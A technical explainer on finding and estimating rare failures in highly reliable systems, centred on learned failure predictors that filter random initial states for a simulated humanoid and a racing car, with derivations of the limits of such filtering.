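# Finding Rare Failures in Highly Robust Systems: Sampled versus Constructed Initial States

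## What counts as a rare failure, and why does random testing miss it?

Rare-failure testing is the part of safety engineering that deals with systems that almost always work. A robot that falls once in a hundred thousand attempts will pass nearly any test of ordinary size, and so will a language model that gives out dangerous instructions once in a million conversations. Testers have to find failures they would not expect to meet by chance, or estimate how often those failures happen. Methods for simulating rare events go back at least to 1951, and researchers now apply them to self-driving cars, aircraft collision avoidance, robots and, more recently, language models.

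A proof of safety would be better than a test, but it usually isn't possible. According to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021), formal verification needs a mathematical model of the system, and neural networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for it. So testers treat the system as a black box. They choose the conditions, run it, and see whether it fails.

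A rare failure is one that is unlikely to appear in a test but likely to occur in deployment, because the deployment is so much larger. Engineering targets give some idea of how rare such failures can be. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite SIL 4, the strictest level of an international safety standard, which requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For language models, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If one query in a million goes wrong, a test of a thousand queries will almost certainly show no failures, while a billion queries will produce about a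 thousand.

### A humanoid that must not fall

The running example here is a simulated humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a controller for it in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each run starts from a standing pose and lasts at most 1,000 steps. A run fails if the humanoid falls, defined as its head dropping below 0.7 metres.

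The pose is the initial state, x, which is everything the tester fixes before the run begins. The operating distribution, P, is the probability distribution over the initial states that the system is expected to start from. For the humanoid, sampling from P means drawing a pose at random from a pool of about 60 million. Uesato and colleagues took these poses from 100,000 recorded runs of another, separately trained controller, leaving out the first ten seconds of each run and every run that ended in a fall.

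Z stands for everything that varies from run to run and that the tester can neither set nor observe, such as noise in the environment or in the controller's choices. The outcome of a run from pose x is c(x, Z), which equals 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. Because the outcome depends on Z, the same pose may lead to a fall in one run and not in another.

- The state failure probability f*(x) is the chance, over Z, that a run from the particular pose x ends in a fall.
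- The failure probability p is the average of f*(x) over poses drawn from P, written p = E[f*(x)].

The failure probability p depends on the tester's threshold as well as on the controller. Raising the threshold from 0.7 metres to one metre would make a deep crouch count as a failure, even if the controller stayed the same. In other domains the threshold is harder to set. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that breaks a traffic rule to avoid a runaway truck, which a strict list of correct behaviours would count as a failure.

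The failure rate p also depends on the distribution P. The pool of poses leaves out every run in which the other controller fell, so a low p is not evidence about how a humanoid behaves just after someone shoves it. Kaur (2026) makes the general point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that finding no failures in samples from one distribution places no upper bound on the failure rate under another, unless the tester has a further assumption linking the two.

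### Finding a failure is a different job from measuring the rate

Uesato and colleagues separate two tasks. In *failure search*, the tester wants one initial state from which the system fails, and stops after finding it. The natural measure of effort is the expected number of runs until the first failure. Developers use the failing states to debug the system or feed them back into training. In *rate estimation*, the tester wants to estimate the failure rate p to within some factor and with a stated reliability, such as getting an estimate between p/3 and 3p in 95 attempts out of 100. Regulators need this estimate, as do developers choosing between two controllers.

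(Corso and colleagues add a third task, finding the *most likely* failure under the operating distribution. It is still a search, with a preference about which failure to bring back.)

A method can be good at finding failures but bad at estimating their probability. Suppose the humanoid falls from some poses with its feet too close together and from others with a twisted torso. A search method that has discovered the narrow stance can keep producing falls without ever trying a twisted torso. The search has succeeded, but if most falls under P come from twisted torsos, the tester has learned very little about p. Estimating p requires reaching every kind of failure that contributes to the total and determining how much each contributes.

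### What random testing costs

The obvious way to do either job is Monte Carlo testing, which means repeatedly drawing a pose from P, running the controller, and recording whether the run ended in a fall. Each run fails with probability p, taken over both the random pose and the noise.

For failure search, the arithmetic is short. One run stays clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all stay clean with probability (1 − p)^n, which for small p is very nearly e^(−np). The first failure takes 1/p runs on average. Now suppose the tester wants to rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence. A system with that rate should then have at most a 5% chance of producing a clean record:

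(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. They also use it in reverse, taking 3/n as an upper 95% limit on the failure rate after n clean runs. Kaur, who credits the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, calculates the exact number of clean trials needed as 2,995 for a rate of 1 in 1,000, 29,956 for 1 in 10,000, and 299,572 for 1 in 100,000.

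The 95% is the chance that the test would have exposed a system that fails at rate p. The probability that this particular controller is safe also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

Good systems can also fail the clean-run test. Suppose the requirement is at most one fall in 100,000 runs, so the tester asks for 300,000 runs without a fall. A controller twice as reliable as required will pass only 22% of the time, and one ten times as reliable will still fail about one time in four. The tester can decide in advance to allow one fall, but then needs about 474,000 runs for the same confidence.

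Estimating p is more expensive again. The estimate is the number of falls divided by n, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). What matters is how large that is compared with p, so divide by p:

relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

Since np is the expected number of falls, precision depends almost entirely on how many falls the tester has collected. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 falls, and 1% requires 10,000. The figures for p = 1 in 100,000 are as follows.

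| Runs | Expected falls | Chance of seeing no fall | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 316% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% | 100% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5.0% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

Ten thousand runs show no failures nine times out of ten. The 10% estimate in the bottom row needs ten million runs, which is possible in a simulator but very slow. Uesato and colleagues spent 231 processor-days on 8 million humanoid runs, so ten million would take about 290 processor-days for one version of one controller. Training the controller had taken fewer than 300,000 runs. At the measured failure rate of about 1 in 110,000, a random test as long as training would still have had about a 6.5% chance of finding no falls.

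Nobody will do ten million runs on a physical robot, or in a car with a safety driver. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) calls plain Monte Carlo "prohibitively inefficient" for vehicles that drive about as well as people or better. It also points out that if dangerous scores become exponentially rarer towards the extreme, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the severity of the event under study.

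All these figures concern the rate per run, but a deployment consists of many runs. To keep the chance of even one fall in a million uses below 1%, p has to be about 1 in 100 million, and showing that by the rule of three takes 300 million clean runs. For tasks with several steps, the calculation depends on further details. In an example from *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), the same clean record covers 169 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

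### Why a good average doesn't help

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the method behind the humanoid controller, normally judge a system by its average score over a sample of runs. This works well enough for most purposes, but very poorly when failures are rare and very harmful.

Suppose an upright run scores 1 point and a fall scores −1,000,000, and the probability of a fall is still p = 1 in 100,000. The true average is about −9 points per run, so the controller does far more harm than good. But a tester who does 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no falls, and would then record an average of exactly 1, with no sign of the problem in the data.

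Uesato and colleagues make the same argument with a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. Any car with more than one such accident per 100 million miles is then worse than no car, and the company needs at least 100 million miles of test driving (300 million, by the rule of three) to be confident that the rate is lower. Uesato and colleagues also calculate that accidents multiply the number of trips needed to estimate the average score by 10^16. That factor is too pessimistic because it comes from a bound that allows for the worst possible spread of scores. If accidents happen about once in 100 million miles, the variance of the score is nearer 10^8 and so is the factor, but this hardly changes the practical conclusion.

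Average score can also improve during training without a steady fall in the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues measured 50 versions of the humanoid controller, saved at even intervals, and found that reliability did not rise steadily, although average scores in this kind of training usually do. The last version was therefore not a safe choice. This makes sense because a fall that occurs once in 100,000 runs gives the learning algorithm almost nothing to learn from. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng describe the same obstacle for driving, where dangerous events are sparse and the space of possible situations has very many dimensions.

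One remedy is to report failures separately instead of including them in the average. Rabanser and colleagues do this with safety violations when they evaluate AI agents, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would otherwise score well.

### Concentrated and diffuse failures

Everything so far has depended only on p, but two controllers with the same p can differ in a way that determines whether cleverer testing helps.

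Suppose p is again 1 in 100,000, with the same pool of 60 million poses. If a controller falls every time from 600 of those poses and never from any other, its failures are *concentrated*. If it falls from every pose with probability 1 in 100,000, perhaps because a rare burst of motor noise will topple it wherever it stands, its failures are *diffuse*. Independent random draws cannot distinguish the two cases, because each run has the same chance of failing in both. Rabanser and colleagues make much the same point about AI agents, noting that an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks has the same accuracy score as one that fails at random at the same rate.

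Rerunning a controller from a pose that has already produced a fall does separate them. The concentrated controller falls again, while the diffuse one almost certainly stays up. For controllers in between, the chance of a second fall from the same pose is E[f*(x)²]/p, because poses are recorded as failures in proportion to their own failure probability.

The distinction between diffuse and concentrated failures also affects how much evidence a test provides. Suppose a tester saves effort by drawing only 30,000 poses and running each ten times. If failures are diffuse, all 300,000 runs count as evidence, but if they are fully concentrated, repeating a pose adds nothing and the test provides only as much evidence as 30,000 runs. Kaur gives the usual correction from survey statistics, which is to divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per group and ρ is the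 correlation within a group. With groups of ten, even a modest ρ of 0.1 cuts the effective number of runs nearly in half.

Now let the tester choose the poses. Whatever the rule for choosing, the resulting failure rate is an average of f*(x) over the chosen poses, and an average can't exceed the maximum. Random drawing fails at rate p. So choosing states can raise the failure rate by a factor of at most

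max f*(x) / p

Uesato and colleagues describe the strategy that would reach this limit. A tester who knew f* would run the single worst pose repeatedly until the controller failed, which takes 1/max f*(x) runs on average. For the concentrated controller, that means one run instead of 100,000. For the diffuse controller, max f*(x) equals p, so the gain is a factor of 1 and no pose is better than a random one. If the controller falls one time in a hundred from the worst pose, the gain is at most a factor of 1,000, and even a tester with perfect knowledge would need a hundred runs on average.

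The humanoid's failures are clearly quite concentrated. A search guided by a learned predictor needed a median of 33 runs to find a fall, which is possible only if some poses fail at least 3% of the time. For language models, Jones and colleagues measure a counterpart of f*(x), the probability that a sampled answer to a fixed query shows the unwanted behaviour. They find that the risk often comes from the few queries where this probability is highest. They also warn that low probabilities add up. A million queries that each fail with probability 1 in 100,000 will produce at least one failure more than 99.99% of the time, even though no query is worse than the others.

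Whether failures are diffuse depends on what the tester controls. If motor noise topples the humanoid and the simulator lets the tester set the noise as well as the pose, the noise moves out of Z and into x. Once everything random is part of x, each run has a fixed outcome, f*(x) is either 0 or 1, and the failures are as concentrated as they can be. Corso and colleagues set up the whole problem this way, with a tester who chooses the complete sequence of disturbances during a run. This makes the search space far larger. Uesato and colleagues leave Z outside the tester's control because they have real-world trials in mind, where the tester can't choose the noise.

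### Where the states come from

Where failures are concentrated, it helps to choose initial states selectively, and there are three broad ways to obtain them. The tester can draw states from P and run them all, which takes the testing effort calculated above. Or the tester can draw a great many states, which takes little compute if they aren't all run, and use a learned estimate of f*(x) to decide which to run. A tester searching for failures runs the highest-scoring candidates, while one estimating the failure rate favours risky states and then corrects the count with weights. Both of these approaches to sampling run the system only from states that were drawn at random.

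The remaining way is to construct the state, either by editing a pose step by step until the humanoid falls or by training a model to generate poses that make it fall. Construction can find failures too rare to turn up in any feasible number of draws from P, but the tester then has to check that the humanoid could ever end up in the constructed pose.

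## How does a learned predictor filter random initial states?

A learned predictor lets a tester look at thousands of poses for every one they run. Uesato and colleagues built one in 2018. They trained a neural network, f, to estimate the state failure probability f*(x) from the pose, and used its scores to choose which poses to run. They called f an adversarial value function, or AVF. (In reinforcement learning, a value function is a learned estimate of how well a run will go from a given state. This one estimates how likely the run is to end in catastrophe.)

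### The search loop

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw n initial states at random from P.
2. Score all of them with f, without running the system.
3. Run the system once, from the state with the highest score.
4. If it fails, stop. If it doesn't, discard the whole batch and go back to step 1.

For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues set n to 10,000, so a search that takes 33 runs screens 330,000 poses and tests 33 of them. Every pose it tests was drawn from P.

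Only the order of the scores matters here. If f rated every pose as ten times more dangerous than it really is, the same poses would win their batches and the search would proceed exactly as before. (The same paper also uses f to estimate p and to pick the most reliable of several agents, and there the relative sizes of the scores matter too.)

### Why not run the pose with the highest score of all?

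A tester who knew f* exactly would skip the batches and run the worst pose repeatedly until the humanoid fell. But f is an estimate learned from limited data, so the highest score in a large pool is quite likely to be wrong.

Suppose f gives one of the 60 million poses a score of 0.9, but the controller never falls from it. A tester who maximises f will keep running that pose without seeing a fall. Excluding that pose may not help much, because f probably scores similar poses too high as well. In the batch version, the pose turns up in only about one batch in 6,000, so the error wastes only an occasional run.

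The batch size n therefore controls how much the tester relies on f. With n = 1, the scores have no effect and the search is plain random testing. As n grows, the search approaches maximising f. Uesato and colleagues chose batches as a simple way to get varied states, and say more sophisticated ways might work much better. Some later testers, including those in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), maximise the predictor directly, even though that paper also treats f as only an approximation to f*.

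### A good controller gives the predictor nothing to learn from

To train f, the tester needs poses labelled "fell" or "stayed up". The finished controller falls only once in 110,000 runs, so even 300,000 runs would produce just two or three falls, far too few to learn what a dangerous pose looks like. Collecting 100 falls would take about 11 million runs, and the tester would then already have found 100 failures without a predictor.

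Uesato and colleagues got around this by training the predictor on runs from worse controllers. A controller trained by reinforcement learning improves through trial and error, and it falls often along the way. By the end of training, its developers have a record of the starting pose and outcome of hundreds of thousands of runs, without any extra runs. Uesato and colleagues call this a *continuation approach*, a mathematical term for working up to a hard problem through easier versions of it.

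But the record mixes many controllers, since the controller keeps changing during training. A pose that toppled an early version may be harmless to the final one. So f also takes as input the fraction of training completed and the amount of random noise added to the controller's actions to make it try new things. With these inputs, f can learn that a fall halfway through training, under heavy noise, is weaker evidence about the final controller than a late fall with no noise.

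Uesato and colleagues also discarded the earliest data, when the agent failed very often. For the humanoid, they kept the last 200,000 of roughly 275,000 runs. This makes sense because an agent early in training falls from almost any pose, so its falls carry little information about which poses are hard. The most useful controllers for training f fall regularly, but mainly from difficult poses.

### When weak agents are a good guide to strong ones

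The continuation approach assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case, in which the state failure probability splits into two factors:

f*(x, agent) = g(x) · h(agent)

Here g(x) measures how difficult the pose is, and h(agent) measures how prone the agent is to falling in general.

To see why this helps, suppose one pose in 1,000 is a narrow stance with g = 0.2, and every other pose has g = 0.0001. Suppose also that a weak agent has h = 1 and a strong one has h = 0.01.

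| | Weak agent (h = 1) | Strong agent (h = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fall from a narrow stance | 20% | 0.2% |
| Chance of a fall from any other pose | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Overall failure probability p | about 3 in 10,000 | about 3 in a million |
| Expected falls in 200,000 runs | 60 | 0.6 |

For both agents, a narrow stance is 2,000 times as dangerous as any other pose. The weak agent's record contains about 60 falls, around 40 of them from narrow stances, which is enough for a predictor to learn from. The strong agent's record will most likely contain one fall or none, which is too few. But h(agent) is the same for every pose in a batch, so it doesn't affect which pose ranks highest. A predictor that learned g from the weak agent will therefore choose the right poses for the strong one.

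The formula can't be exactly true of the real humanoid. The poses that ranked highest in their batches made the median controller fall about 3% of the time. Since no probability can exceed 1, an earlier version could be at most about 33 times as prone to falling under the formula, or one fall in 3,300 runs. The training record evidently contained thousands of falls, so earlier versions must have been much worse than that. The search still works as long as the poses that are most dangerous for weak agents are also, roughly, the most dangerous for the strong one.

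Corso and colleagues describe the assumption similarly, and think it suits systems that learn their behaviour. I expect it to hold for most failures, but I can easily imagine exceptions.

A skilled controller can fail in ways that earlier versions did not. Suppose that late in training the humanoid learns to recover from a lean with a fast lunge, which nearly always works but trips it when its feet are crossed. Earlier versions never lunged, so they rarely fell from crossed feet, and f gives those poses low scores. A pose with a low score is almost never selected from a batch of 10,000, so the filtered search would be worse than random testing at finding these falls. The search results wouldn't reveal this, because the search stops at the first fall of any kind.

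The labels in the training record are also unreliable. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* points out that a failure during training may come from an exploratory action rather than a difficult initial state. *DreamTest* (2026), a later method in the same family, notes that labels become outdated, since the final agent may handle a state where an earlier version failed.

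### The two predictors

Uesato and colleagues tried the method on the humanoid and on a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. The car drives alone, and a run fails if the car hits a wall. The initial state is the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers that give the positions and curvatures of points along it.

For driving, f is a small, ordinary neural network with four layers of 32 units, and it outputs a probability. Training it took 4.5 minutes on one graphics processor.

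The humanoid needed something different because the better versions of the controller fell so rarely, even during training. Its predictor works by looking up similar cases. A small network turns each pose, together with the training progress and noise level, into a point in a 16-dimensional space. To score a new pose, the predictor finds the 32 nearest points in the training record and gives each a weight that shrinks with distance. The score is then

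f(x) = (b + total weight of the neighbours that fell) / (2b + total weight of all neighbours)

where b is a small number that the predictor learns. Suppose b is 0.01 and all 32 neighbours have a weight of 0.5. If two of them fell, the score is 1.01/16.02, or about 6%. If none fell, it is about 0.06%. A handful of falls can therefore affect the scores of nearby poses straight away, whereas an ordinary network might need many more examples.

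If a pose resembles nothing in the record, all the weights are close to zero and the score is close to b/2b, or one half. Uesato and colleagues intended this to express uncertainty. But one half is a very high score for a controller that falls once in 110,000 runs, so any such pose would probably have the highest score in its batch. The search could then find new kinds of failure, or it could waste runs on poses that are merely unusual.

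Uesato and colleagues chose the number of layers and neighbours by checking predictions against held-out training data. They didn't tune anything on the search results, and they didn't tune n at all, because a real tester would have a fixed budget of runs and no chance to practise.

### How quickly the search found failures

Uesato and colleagues tested five separate agents in each domain and took steps to make failures rare. Training the cars on tracks with sharper turns cut their failure probability about 20-fold, and giving the humanoids demonstrations from another controller cut theirs about fourfold. For each humanoid, they tested the version that looked most reliable, which was not necessarily the last one.

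The expected number of runs to the first failure was estimated from 20,000 runs per agent with the predictor and 5 million with random testing. Under random testing, the humanoid fell once in every 110,000 runs. At that rate, 5 million runs produce about 45 falls, so the random-testing figures for the humanoid are accurate to within roughly 15%.

| Method | Lowest of five agents | Median | Highest |
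|---|---|---|---|
| **Driving** | | | |
| Random testing | 200 | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| Predictor, n = 100 | 4 | 23 | 61 |
| Predictor, n = 1,000 (main setting) | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Predictor, n = 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **Humanoid** | | | |
| Random testing | 60,000 | 110,000 | 180,000 |
| Predictor, n = 1,000 | 57 | 173 | 220 |
| Predictor, n = 10,000 (main setting) | 19 | 33 | 56 |
| Predictor, n = 100,000 | 7 | 11 | 25 |

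The predictor helped with all five agents, which is enough to show that the benefit wasn't a fluke of one training run. In the main setting, it reduced the number of runs by a factor of 65 to 250 for driving and 2,100 to 3,800 for the humanoid. These reductions also support the assumption behind the continuation approach, at least for the failures the search found. If weak and strong humanoids fell from unrelated poses, a predictor trained mostly on weak ones could hardly have found a fall in 33 runs.

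The savings in time are smaller. Random testing took 77 hours to find one humanoid fall, while the predictor took 6 minutes, which is about 770 times faster. DeepMind (2019), the company where most of the team worked, described the result as finding in minutes what would have taken days. But training the predictor took another 70 minutes, and when Uesato and colleagues include that, the speedup is 61-fold. (An appendix gives the training time as 50 minutes, which would make it about 82-fold.)

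The runs in those 77 hours took about 2.5 seconds each on average. At that speed, 33 runs take less than a minute and a half, so most of the 6 minutes probably went on drawing and scoring 330,000 poses. Training the predictor and finding one fall took 76 minutes, enough time for about 1,800 random runs. If a controller falls more often than roughly once in 1,800 runs, a tester who wants a single failure may as well test at random. The predictor is more useful to a tester who wants many failures, because it needs to be trained only once.

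### Larger batches

The table also includes Uesato and colleagues' results with n ten times smaller and ten times larger. Larger batches helped in both domains, and even the smallest were far better than random testing.

Making the batch size n ten times larger can cut the expected number of runs by a factor of ten at most. If a batch of 100,000 poses is split into ten batches of 10,000, the pose that the predictor ranks highest in the large batch must also rank highest in its own small batch. Its chance of failure therefore can't exceed the sum of the chances for the top poses in the ten small batches. For the humanoid, increasing n from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the median number of runs by a factor of about five, and increasing it to 100,000 cut the median by a further factor of three. For driving, the factors were 4.6 and 1.7, although a search that already takes only five runs can't improve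 much.

The danger of relying too heavily on f did not appear in these experiments, but it is still unclear whether maximising f outright would have worked, because even 100,000 poses are only one six-hundredth of the humanoid's pool.

### Replaying old failures

Developers who have a record of every initial state from which the agent failed during training could skip the predictor and run the finished agent from those states. Uesato and colleagues also tested this method, starting with the failures that occurred under the least noise, most recent first, and then moving on to noisier ones. Ordering the failures by recency alone worked slightly worse.

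For the humanoid, replay needed a median of 10,000 runs to find a fall, 11 times fewer than random testing and about 300 times more than the predictor. In the worst reported case it needed 220,000 runs, more than random testing needed for any of the five agents. So a pose that had once toppled the humanoid was, on the whole, only a little more dangerous to the finished controller than a random one. The predictor did much better with the same record because it could combine many old falls and apply the pattern to poses the humanoid had never tried.

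Replay can also miss failures. It found none for one of the five humanoids or for any of the cars, even though the least reliable car crashed on about one random track in 200. An agent can learn to handle every state on the list of old failures and still fail on others. Training covers only a tiny part of the possible states. The humanoid has 60 million poses, and 275,000 runs can include less than half a percent of them. A replay that finds no failures is therefore good evidence that the agent has overcome its old ones, but very weak evidence that it has no others.

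Old failures can also distort the comparison between search methods, because some later methods start their search from recorded failures and may get credit for finding them again. *DreamTest* deals with this by rerunning the final agent and counting only new failures.

### Would the cross-entropy method have worked?

The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the 1990s, was already a standard way to steer random draws towards failures. It needs no earlier agents. The tester draws initial states from an adjustable probability distribution, runs the system from each one, and keeps those that led to failures. The tester then adjusts the distribution to make similar states more likely, and repeats the process.

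Uesato and colleagues rejected the cross-entropy method because each of their runs gives only a pass or a fail. If no run in the first sample fails, the method has no failures to adjust the distribution towards. Kroese's *Cross-Entropy Method* gives 1,000 as a typical sample size for each round. For a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 runs, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 1% chance of including a fall.

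The usual remedy is a graded score. The tester could record how low the humanoid's head dropped, rather than only whether it fell. In the method Kroese describes, the tester keeps the worst 1% to 10% of runs in each round, whether or not they failed, and adjusts the distribution towards them. The next sample is then worse overall, so the threshold for the worst runs moves closer to a real failure with each round. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a variant that replaces the hard line between pass and fail with a gradual transition, so that every run in the sample contributes.

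This has worked for failures about as rare as the humanoid's. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* scored each run by its shortest time to a collision and studied events with probabilities down to about 1 in 100,000. The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random sampling. That is a much smaller gain than the predictor achieved, although the experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. The method also needed many runs to set up. For one of the two driving systems, learning the distribution took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. Since 500,000 random runs would already have included about six of the rarest events, a tester looking for a single failure would have gained nothing from the method.

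A graded score would therefore have given the cross-entropy method a signal to optimize on the humanoid, and Uesato and colleagues already had one, since they rewarded the controller in proportion to its head height. It is less clear whether optimizing this score would have led to falls. A controller might crouch deeply and recover without ever being in danger of falling, in which case a search for low head height would find crouches instead of falls.

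More recent work shows that pass/fail results suffice if failures are common enough. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, used the cross-entropy method on language models answering variations of school mathematics problems, and recorded only whether each answer was right. Most of the failure rates of interest were between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and they drew up to 100,000 questions in each round. At a failure rate of 0.025%, a round of 100,000 questions contains about 25 failures. If a round contained none, they left the distribution unchanged and tried again, and they excluded cases where failures were too rare to measure reliably.

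The 2018 objection is about sample size. By the rule of three, someone testing the median humanoid would need about 330,000 runs in the first round to be 95% sure of seeing a fall. For a controller that reliable, the tester has to make failures more common, either by using near misses as a guide or by learning from agents that fall more often.

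## Why does filtering random states stop working as failures get rarer?

A predictor can select a failing state only if random sampling has already put one in the batch. For a humanoid that falls once in 110,000 runs, a batch of 10,000 poses contains a dangerous one often enough for filtering to work. If a controller falls only once in a billion runs, nearly every batch contains only safe poses, so even a perfect predictor can't find a failure.

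### The limit on any filter

The derivation below was made for this report and is not a published result about testing, but it relies only on the search loop and the definition of p.

The tester draws n states from P and runs one of them. Whatever the rule for choosing, the chosen state can't be more dangerous than the most dangerous one in the batch. The largest of n probabilities also can't exceed their sum. Averaged over batches, this gives

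chance that the run fails ≤ E[max f*(x)] ≤ E[f*(x₁) + … + f*(xₙ)] = np

So the search needs at least 1/(np) runs on average to find a failure. Each run uses a batch of n states, so the tester scores at least n × 1/(np) = 1/p states on average. Random testing takes 1/p runs on average, so filtering can reduce the number of runs by at most a factor of n.

If a random state fails with probability p, a random tester draws about 1/p states for each failure it finds, and runs them all. A perfect filter lets the tester run fewer of those states, but the tester still has to draw and score about 1/p of them.

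This limit follows from a general result that Block and Polyanskiy (2023) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*. If a rule picks one of n independent draws from P, the chance that its pick lands in any given set of states is at most n times the probability of that set under P. This is because the pick can land in the set only if at least one of the n draws does, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the draws' individual probabilities. The bound holds for every possible rule, so even a better predictor cannot exceed it.

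*BOND* (2024), a paper on picking the best of N answers from a language model, gives a formula that shows how narrowly the filter favors the top scores. If no two scores tie, picking the best of n multiplies a state's original probability by n·u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of states that score lower. With n = 10,000, the highest-scoring pose becomes 10,000 times more likely to be run, and a pose with one in 10,000 scoring above it becomes about 3,700 times more likely. But a pose with one in 1,000 scoring above it is run only 0.45 times as often as under random testing. The filter makes a failing pose more likely to be run only if its score is in roughly the top 0.09%.

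### Checking the limit against the humanoid

The humanoid results from 2018 cover three batch sizes, so they allow a direct check. The table takes p as 1 in 110,000.

| Batch size n | Fewest runs possible, 1/(np) | Median runs observed | Poses scored per fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110 | 173 | 173,000 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 33 | 330,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 11 | 1.1 million |

(The observed figures are medians over five agents, and the agent with the median failure rate may not be the one with the median search time. The limit also holds agent by agent, since the largest reduction at n = 10,000 was 3,800-fold.)

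The predictor reached 64% of the best possible failure rate per run with the smallest batches, but only 10% with the largest. Part of the shortfall probably comes from errors in f, which matter more when only the highest score counts. But even the worst poses may not cause a fall every time, in which case even a perfect predictor couldn't have found one in 1.1 runs. The published figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

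Measuring the middle term of the derivation, E[max f*(x)], would settle this. It stays at p for any batch size n if failures are diffuse, but grows in proportion to n until it nears 1 if they are concentrated. Jones and colleagues measured the counterpart of this maximum for language models and found that the logarithm of the highest failure probabilities follows a power law in the number of queries. They could extrapolate it from the ten riskiest queries in a small sample. Their forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

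A tester could use the same kind of forecast to decide whether larger batches are worth running. The forecast is much easier to make for a language model, because a single calculation gives the probability of a particular answer. For the humanoid, the tester would have to run each pose many times to measure its f*(x).

### What a larger batch buys

Suppose drawing and scoring a state takes s seconds and running the system takes r seconds. Each batch then costs ns + r, and the tester needs at least 1/(np) batches, so

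time per failure ≥ s/p + r/(np)

Raising n shrinks only the second term. The two terms are equal when n reaches r/s, so raising n further can at most halve the total.

For the humanoid, r was about 2.5 seconds and the 6-minute search implies an s of about 0.8 milliseconds, so r/s is around 3,000. The main setting of n = 10,000 was already above that. At the same speeds, finding a fall would take about 10 minutes with batches of 1,000, 6 minutes with 10,000 and 16 minutes with 100,000. The largest batches would have been the slowest, but they needed the fewest runs, so they would still have been the best choice on a physical robot, where each run needs a person standing by.

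In the next table, n stays at 10,000 while failures get rarer. The table assumes a perfect predictor and 10 milliseconds per score, the time *DreamTest* reports for an ensemble of ten models.

| Failure probability p | Runs with random testing | Fewest runs with filtering | Fewest states scored | Scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 1,000 | 10 million | 28 hours |
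| 1 in a billion | 1 billion | 100,000 | 1 billion | 116 days |

Filtering reduces the number of runs by a factor of 10,000 compared with random testing in both the top and bottom rows. But in the bottom row it still requires 100,000 runs, which is not feasible on a physical robot, and the scoring takes 116 days unless the tester spreads it over parallel hardware.

The tester can raise n to a million, which cuts the minimum to 1,000 runs, or to a billion, which cuts it to one or two, but still has to score a billion states either way. The predictor also has to be accurate about the single highest-scoring state in a batch of a million or a billion, which is much harder than being accurate about the highest of 10,000.

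The one way to score fewer than 1/p states is to rerun the winning state instead of discarding it with its batch. Suppose p is 1 in a billion because one pose in 30 million makes the controller fall 3% of the time. A perfect predictor would find such a pose after about 30 million draws, and about 33 reruns would then produce a fall. This requires about one thirty-third as much scoring, but it commits 33 runs to a state chosen by a single score, which discarding the batch was meant to prevent.

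### False alarms

So far the predictor has been perfect. The calculation looks much worse for one that makes mistakes, even if it makes few of them.

Suppose one state in a million fails every time it is run, and the rest are safe. A predictor flags half of the failing states and wrongly flags 0.1% of the safe ones. Out of a billion random states, 1,000 fail, and the predictor flags 500 of them along with about a million safe states. The tester therefore has to run about 2,000 flagged states for each failure found.

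Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent in most uses of machine learning, 99.95% of the states flagged here are safe because safe states far outnumber unsafe ones.

The saving over random testing is still large, at 500-fold. In general it is close to

share of failing states flagged / share of safe states flagged

as long as failures are much rarer than false alarms. The ratio doesn't improve as failures get rarer. If one state in a billion fails, the same predictor still saves a factor of 500, and the tester needs 2 million runs per failure. This is really the earlier limit again. Flagging 0.1% of states is much like picking one from every 1,000, which could save a factor of 1,000 at best, and this predictor loses half of that by missing half of the failures.

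When one state in a million fails, the same tester would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 220,000 for one run in ten to fail. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low would take about 670,000 states that the tester knows to be safe, with no false alarms.

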